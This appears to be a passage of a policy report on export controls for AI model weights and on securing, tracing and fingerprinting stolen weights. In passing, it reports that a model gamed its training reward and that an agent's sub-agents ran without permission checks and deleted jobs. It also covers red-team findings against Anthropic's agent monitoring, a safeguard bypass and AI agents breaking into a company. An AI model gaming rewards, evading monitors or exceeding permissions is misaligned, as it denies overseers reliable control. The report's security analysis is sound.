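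A US developer could therefore apparently sell its closed weights to an ordinary private company in Shenzhen without a licence, although BIS would require one for a single H100. No published rule specifically prevents the sale, but few developers would want to make it, and the government would probably intervene if one tried.

Weights that a foreign company trains abroad are mostly outside the EAR. Now that section 734.9(l) is gone, training a model on US chips doesn't by itself make the weights subject to US rules. Even a model that a foreign company fine-tuned from closed US weights would rarely exceed the usual 25% limit on controlled US content, because unlisted weights don't normally count towards it.

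BIS can restrict weights indirectly, through the conditions on chip sales. Under the January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China, cloud companies that receive the chips must agree not to transfer model weights trained on them, according to the National Law Review. That obligation comes from the chip licence, so it doesn't apply to someone who trained a similar model on smuggled hardware.

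A new control on weights could face a constitutional objection, because US courts protect some computer code as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The objection is probably strongest when a developer wants to publish its weights and weaker when a company wants to send a secret file to one foreign customer.

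### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government has found ways to control models without a published rule on weights. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system that grew out of a June 2026 executive order. The administration has not released the framework behind it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

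Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was much more direct in a letter to the AI developer Anthropic on 12 June. He demanded a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including deemed exports. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards against hacking, three days earlier. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, in The Straits Times, reports that the requirement applied to every destination and to foreign nationals anywhere. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

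The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Lutnick also cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

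4E091 was still in the regulations at the time, but it would have been poorly suited to this purpose. As a US company, Anthropic could have used the exception to send weights to most of the world. The entry also controlled the weights themselves, whereas the officials were concerned about what people could do with a model they accessed over the internet.

The letter's main legal weakness is that it named the "models" without distinguishing the weights from access to them. Under the letter, Anthropic would plainly have needed a licence to copy the weights to a server in Germany. But a customer in Germany who asks Fable 5 a question receives text, and the weights stay where they are. Experts told Reuters that developers generally provide models by remote access, which the export regulations don't control. BIS's own 2009 opinion on cloud computing supports them.

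The government evidently thought the first letter covered access too. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5 and stated that exports to them no longer needed a licence. He also exempted the foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. These exemptions would make little sense if the first letter had covered only sending the weights abroad.

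The letter therefore restricted both weights and access in practice, but its legal basis is much firmer for the weights. The existing definition of an export requires a shipment, a transmission or a release of technology, and access to a hosted model doesn't easily fit it. A supporter of the letter could argue that the 2018 act is broad and that a foreign military gains the same benefit from a hosted model as from a copy of the file. That is a reasonable argument for Congress to extend the law.

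Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards. The National Law Review reported later in July that Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US institutions. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic had kept the Mythos model from wide release before the order, and lifting a licence requirement doesn't oblige a company to offer its product.

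A letter of this kind gives only limited control over stored copies. Under it, the developer must not move or share its weights, but a foreign company that already has a copy may not know about the letter. Reddie notes that leading US developers keep their weights in the United States, so there may be few such copies. The letter would not cover published weights, since they are not subject to the EAR.

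### Data centres that train models for restricted companies

The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, but its data-centre control, section 744.24, can affect who receives them. That control counts the computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" restricted companies, mainly Chinese ones. Holland & Knight report that, in BIS's explanation of the rule, "for" includes cases in which the data centre's customer is not Chinese but does one of three things:

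- trains models for a restricted company
- takes part in training them
- provides models to a restricted company.

Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a customer in Shenzhen. The chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, over the limit of 12 million. A supplier that has reason to know of the arrangement needs a licence to send the data centre more chips, even if nobody in China logs in.

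However, the licence covers only the chips. Once the Singapore company finishes training, it can normally send the weights to Shenzhen without asking BIS, because they are foreign-made and no longer subject to the EAR. The supplier may have done nothing wrong if it had no reason to know this would happen. The old direct product rule could have applied to the weights, but only if the model was large enough.

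The wording on providing models is also hard to apply. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including Chinese companies. If this counted as providing a model to those companies, a data centre could need licensed chips because a tenant had released an open model. BIS probably didn't intend that, but Holland & Knight's account of the explanation contains no exception for published weights. It is also unclear how much computing power to count when a customer trains one model and sells copies in ten countries.

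### The engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described how a Chinese company had trained a model abroad without moving any chips. That March, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. They loaded the data onto about 300 Nvidia-equipped servers that their employer had rented in a data centre there, and they planned to bring the trained model back to China.

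The Journal reported 80 terabytes of data. That would be about 1.3 terabytes per drive if it is the total for all 60 drives, or 5.3 if each engineer carried that much, and both are ordinary amounts for a hard drive. Some later reports gave 4.8 petabytes, multiplying 80 terabytes by 60 drives, but no hard drive on sale at the time could hold 80 terabytes.

US export law had little to do with the drives. Training data that a Chinese company collected in China would not normally be subject to the EAR. The weights would have been foreign-made, and companies did not yet have to comply with the rule containing 4E091. Even if it had been in force, the model was probably too small. If the servers held 2,400 H100s and ran at half their advertised speed, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have taken

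10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (2,400 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 42 million seconds, or about 16 months.

The November 2026 rule would affect the same project through its rented chips. On the same assumption, they have a combined TPP of about 38 million, more than three times the limit. Anyone converting the data centre to that use would now need a licence, but the engineers could still carry the finished weights to China without one.

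### What customs could have seen

Customs officers in Beijing and in Malaysia could have seen 60 hard drives in four suitcases, and might have asked why four travellers needed so many or whether the drives were for sale. They could not have told from the outside that the drives contained training data. If the data were encrypted, plugging a drive into a computer would not have revealed this either.

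The return trip would have been even harder to notice. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on one small drive. Malaysia began requiring permits for advanced US chips that July, but the requirement doesn't cover files. Chinese customs had no reason to stop a Chinese company from bringing its own model home, and no US official was present at either border.

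The engineers didn't need to carry the weights, because 200 gigabytes of weights takes less than half an hour to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Sending 80 terabytes of training data at that speed takes about 7.4 days, so a suitcase saves time only for the data going out.

Keeping a disk of model weights in a bonded warehouse does almost nothing to control the weights. The warehouse's stock records can be accurate about the disk while copies of the file are in other countries. Releasing the disk from the warehouse doesn't change the legal status of the weights, and the copies remain even if the disk is destroyed.

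The country where the weights are stored can matter, though, because the EAR covers foreign files in the United States as well as foreign goods. A Malaysian company's unpublished weights would become subject to US rules if the company shipped them on a disk through Los Angeles or kept a readable copy with a cloud provider in Virginia. Downloading that copy to Malaysia would be an export from the United States, although it would normally need no licence. Many foreign developers rent storage from American cloud companies, so they are far more likely to come under the EAR through cloud storage than through a warehouse.

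## Can stored model weights be secured, counted or traced?

A developer can make stored weights hard to steal, but nobody can reliably count the copies. Investigators can often link a stolen model to its source if they find it and can examine its weights.

### Size and transfer time

A weights file takes up the number of parameters (individual weights) times the number of bytes for each. For one trillion parameters at one byte each, that is

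10<sup>12</sup> × 1 byte = 1 terabyte,

which fits on one ordinary drive. A byte is eight bits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer the file in

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Leading developers seldom publish the size of their closed models, but Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report. A thief can shrink the file by rounding the weights. At four bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes and usually loses only a little quality.

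Rounding also reduces the hardware the thief needs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one eight-chip server, with 640 gigabytes, could hold the rounded model. The one-byte version needs two servers. Each server costs about $281,000, based on the price in a recent US indictment, so chip controls would do little to stop somebody from running a stolen model privately. Offering it to millions of users would take far more chips.

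The large size of model weights still helps defenders somewhat, because limiting how fast data can leave a system makes a theft take longer and gives them more time to notice it. Anthropic began limiting this rate on the systems that hold its weights when it tightened its security in May 2025, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send 500 gigabytes |
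|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

A low limit is practical because a model's normal output is small. A 700-word answer is about 4 kilobytes, so a terabyte equals 250 million such answers. A very popular service might send that many in a day, and a theft could go unnoticed in its total traffic, so the developer has to set limits for each machine or cluster. A patient thief could still split the file among many machines and stay below the limit on each.

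### Why a stocktake can't reveal a theft

Someone who steals model weights copies the file and leaves the original in place, so a stocktake that would reveal stolen servers would not reveal the theft. A checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, would not reveal it either, because copying does not alter the file.

Even the lawful copies are hard to count. If a cloud company runs the trillion-parameter model on 10,000 H100s, with 16 chips for each copy, the chips' memory holds 625 copies, which disappear when the power goes off. The number also changes throughout the day as operators start and stop servers. An inventory of the places that may hold the weights is more useful than a count of copies, and the owner can keep it up to date.

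A model's weights can be stored in many places. Anthropic's February report listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service. It also listed versions for US national security agencies on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor how people used them. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, or snapshots of the unfinished model. Anthropic used one in February 2026 to undo three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, after the model had begun to game its reward. Backups add more copies. Carelessness also adds copies, since weights sometimes sit on researchers' own machines and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI.

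Retired models add to the total because some developers have promised not to delete them. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This helps researchers who want to study old models, and Anthropic also considered the models' possible interests. But the company must now protect a growing archive indefinitely.

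### Protecting archives, backups and running models

An archived model is the easiest to protect because nobody needs to run it. The developer can encrypt the file, put the drive in a safe and disconnect it from every network. A thief then needs both the drive and the key. The difficulty is keeping the key for decades. If the developer loses it, the model is lost too, but each spare copy gives a thief another place to look.

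Backups usually stay online, so storing the key separately from the file matters more. In a common arrangement, one key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the first. The second key never leaves a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that decrypts data on request without revealing its own key. Anyone who copies the backup gets only encrypted data. But an intruder who takes over a server with permission to make such requests can have the module decrypt the first key, then use it to decrypt the weights.

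Developers therefore restrict who can request access to the weights. Under two-person access, a second employee has to approve each request, so a thief has to recruit an accomplice or steal two identities. This works best for requests made by people, because automated programs often load weights thousands of times a day and nobody could approve each of those requests by hand.

A running model is the hardest to protect, since ordinary chips can't calculate with encrypted weights. Confidential computing narrows the gap in four steps:

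1. The processor measures the software on the server and signs the result with a key built into the chip.
2. A separate key service compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the service sends the file key in a form that only that processor can read.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside memory that the server's own administrators can't read.

This should stop a cloud company's ordinary staff from copying a customer's model. It is less reliable against a laboratory that physically has the chip, because Nvidia did not design its version to resist advanced physical attacks. It also can't protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that leaks them.

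Stolen weights may be more dangerous than the product they came from. Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos 5.

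### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. A summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded government operations. The scale defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

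| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The levels are targets, and whether a company meets one is a matter of judgement. A company could install every measure RAND suggests for SL3 and still lose its weights to a criminal who found a mistake. SL5 is still being worked out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres, aims only for security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

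### What developers claim in 2026

In February, Anthropic was unusually specific about its security, claiming protection against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. The claim excluded state attackers with new chains of software flaws. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This group includes many of the people best placed to steal the weights. The claim seems to fall between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale.

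According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic repeated the exclusions in August and added that no frontier developer could yet stop such state attackers. The ten controls Anthropic lists include limits on outgoing traffic, two-person access and hourly logins for privileged accounts. The public version omits caveats on six of the ten and doesn't identify the six, so outsiders can't tell how much to rely on any of them.

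OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more general and does not name a RAND level. It lists encryption of weights in storage and in transit, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and physical inspections of the buildings that house the weights. In October 2026 OpenAI said its security programme was designed to protect against threats up to and including nation states. This is a goal, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's view that no developer has succeeded.

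Many AI companies at least commit to securing their model weights. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found this commitment in 11 companies' policies in its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's policy recommends stronger security for the industry than the company claims for itself. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, the recommendation names SL4 and covers insiders up to the chief executive.

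Developers have also had to defend against attacks by AI models, including their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April, after staff concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI has also tightened security in the environments where it trains and tests models, and reported great cost and delay to its research.

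These measures make theft harder, but Anthropic expects weights to become a more attractive target as it closes other ways of extracting a model's abilities. It also expects its exposure to grow as it adds data centres run by companies with uneven security.

### What outside assessors have found

No outside assessor appears to have published a finding that any leading developer meets a particular RAND security level. OpenAI has audits and certificates under general information-security standards. The auditors check that a company has sensible controls and follows them, but they don't normally try to break in with the resources of an intelligence agency.

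The most relevant published test examined a related system, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. In February and March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking that monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. This is a poor result for a control that should catch a model misbehaving near sensitive systems, but the test didn't establish whether the employee could have taken weights. Anthropic acknowledged errors in its security processes in April, and judged that the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

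Assessors may soon be able to report more. Anthropic has given METR and other evaluators "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It is unclear whether they will test how well the weights are protected.

An assessor could settle, for example, the dispute over cloud companies. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether Anthropic can meet its own security standard while other companies host its weights. The standard covers corporate espionage, and a host's staff control the machines. Good encryption can probably stop a technician who can touch a server but has no authorised access to the weights. A theft ordered by the cloud company's executives would be much harder to stop. An outside team with permission to attempt a theft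 could find out how much help a thief would need.

### The intrusions and arrest of 2026

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic in less than 12 hours through third-party business software. The agents read meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems but said they had not reached source code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

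The intrusion is good evidence that a leading developer's office systems can be weak. It is only slight evidence about how secure the weights are, because Anthropic says it keeps them on separate parts of its network. Only Anthropic has said that Cathedral didn't cross that boundary, and Cathedral may not have tried. A real spy would also have kept going, since internal messages can reveal who has access to what.

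In August, Anthropic disclosed an earlier incident with the same outcome. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key that let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They could send the model questions, but Anthropic found that they had not reached its weights.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer the following week. The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations or trying to, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* notes that the prosecutors' complaint does not explain what the recordings were for.

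OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. That is weaker than a finding that no theft occurred, and the investigation was continuing. A microphone would be poorly suited to stealing weights, but it could pick up training methods, which are also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that even a short conversation can give some of them away.

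None of these disclosures established that a leading model's weights had been stolen. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has occurred, because a successful thief would leave the originals in place and have strong reason not to reveal the theft.

### Tracing a copy through access logs

An access log records which account opened a file, when, from which machine and how much data it read. After a suspected theft, investigators can look for an account that read the whole file without a reason to, or a machine that sent out several hundred gigabytes. Companies send the logs to a separate system so that a thief can't edit them.

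Logs can also be missing because nobody switched them on. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who set an agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and whose AI use the company did not log. Some of the agent's sub-agents ran without permission checks, and one deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but can't confirm it without logs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone, and they might not have noticed if the sub-agent had copied something instead.

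Even when a company has the records, it may check them late. US prosecutors alleged that Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year. He allegedly avoided detection by pasting their contents into a notes application and converting the notes to PDFs (ABC News, *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*). Google questioned him in December 2023 after learning of some uploads. In August 2026 prosecutors asked for a sentence of nearly six years for stealing trade secrets. Ding, who had been acquitted of economic espionage, asked for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*).

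Ding's files described data-centre technology. His alleged method would not have worked for a terabyte of model weights, so their size protects them from theft by that method.

### Fingerprints and what survives further training

A log can reveal a possible theft, while a fingerprint can be used to test where a suspect model came from. The simplest fingerprint is a checksum, which identifies an exact copy with near certainty but no longer matches if a single weight changes.

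Comparing the weights themselves works better. Training starts from random numbers, so two separately trained models would use the same internal unit for the same job only by chance. If unit 17 of one model closely resembles unit 17 of the other, and so on through thousands of units, the models almost certainly share an ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. In outline, the test measures how similar two models are, shuffles the units of one at random many times, and counts how often a shuffled version matches the other model at least as closely. For unrelated models, the original order has a one in 1,000 chance of matching better than all of 999 shuffles.

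Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 openly released models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after one of the models had been trained on a lot more text. A thief could defeat the simple version by reordering a model's units, which doesn't change its answers, so the researchers developed a second test that first matches up units by how they respond. It worked even when they had retrained individual layers from scratch, though it doesn't give exact probabilities.

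Both tests need the suspect's weights, which a thief won't hand over. If investigators can only question the suspect model, they need a fingerprint that shows in its answers. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained 11 models to give a fixed, odd reply to a secret phrase, without affecting their normal behaviour. The reply generally survived later fine-tuning on other data. However, a thief who knows to look for it could filter out strange replies or try to train them away. The developer also has to add this fingerprint before the theft.

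Planted marks could serve some of the same purposes as serial numbers. A developer could give each cloud company a copy with a different secret phrase, then use the phrase to identify whose copy was stolen. But a thief with copies from two clouds could compare them to find the differences. All the copies within one cloud would also share a mark, so it wouldn't identify the server or the person.

No fingerprint helps trace a stolen model while the thief runs it privately. Investigators traced the smuggled rack in Shanghai by its serial numbers only after someone had found it, and a stolen model is much easier to hide than a rack.

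Weight comparison also fails against distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. The weights don't match because the copier starts from different random numbers or from a different model. In September 2026, US officials accused Chinese firms of copying American models this way (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) also covers distillation, including one illicit case that involved its most capable class of models.

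Limits on outgoing data can't stop distillation either. Anthropic counts an attack that uses about 10,000 transcripts as successful if they measurably improve the copier's model. At 50 kilobytes each, the transcripts total 500 megabytes, or 1/2,000 the size of the trillion-parameter file, and the copier gets them through the normal service.

### Are keys a digital customs bond?

Anyone may store an encrypted weights file, but nobody can use it until the key-holder releases the key, much as goods can't lawfully leave a bonded warehouse until customs releases them. A regulator and the developer could each hold half of the key, which would resemble the joint custody of a US bonded warehouse.

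The comparison with bonded goods works fairly well for an offline archive. If the only readable copy of the weights is on a sealed drive, a thief has to break the seal to read it, and an inspector can check the seal as they would on a crate of servers. But the inspector has to trust that no other readable copy exists. Customs takes charge of goods when they arrive at the border, whereas a developer has had readable weights since training began and could have kept another copy.

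Encrypting stored weights is like holding chips in bond only until someone uses the key. When customs releases 50 servers from a stock of 200, the other 150 are still in bond, but a person who decrypts one copy of the weights can make a thousand more, so the encryption on the remaining files no longer protects anything. Confidential computing postpones this by releasing the key only to approved processors, which keeps the weights protected even while the model runs. That is the closest digital equivalent of a bond, as long as the hardware and software remain secure.

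A customs bond in the strict sense is also a financial guarantee, under which a guarantor pays if the importer fails to meet its obligations. A government could demand a similar guarantee from a developer, but it would have trouble knowing when to collect, because the kind of count that reveals missing goods would not reveal that weights had been taken.

### Published weights and the comparison with chips

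No one controls access to openly released weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users run them on their own hardware, outside the developer's oversight, and can remove the safeguards. The developer can delete its download page, but it can't recall existing copies or make users install a safer version.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, supported open weights in a July 2026 letter, arguing that defenders need capable models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, its staff used open models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had blocked some of the work. This benefit is real, but a developer has to weigh it before publishing the weights, because it can't undo the release afterwards.

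The table compares chips with closed weights, except where it mentions published ones.

| | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs an advanced factory | Takes minutes and leaves the original in place |
| Counting | Inspectors can count them, or check a sample | The owner can list approved locations, but nobody can show that no other copy exists |
| Serial numbers | Each chip has its own number and usually a secret key | Identical copies share one checksum; planted marks can distinguish batches |
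| Ageing | Newer chips do the same work with less electricity | The file doesn't wear out, but better models overtake it |
| Power | None in storage; a great deal when many run together | None on an offline drive; running the model takes chips and power |
| Border checks | Officers can open the crate and read the labels | Officers may see a drive, but see nothing if the file crosses a network |
| Recall after loss | Police can seize a chip that they find | Deleting one copy doesn't affect the others; published weights can't be recalled |
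| Best point of control | The factory and each sale, followed by surprise inspections | The systems that hold the keys and readable copies, before the first leak |
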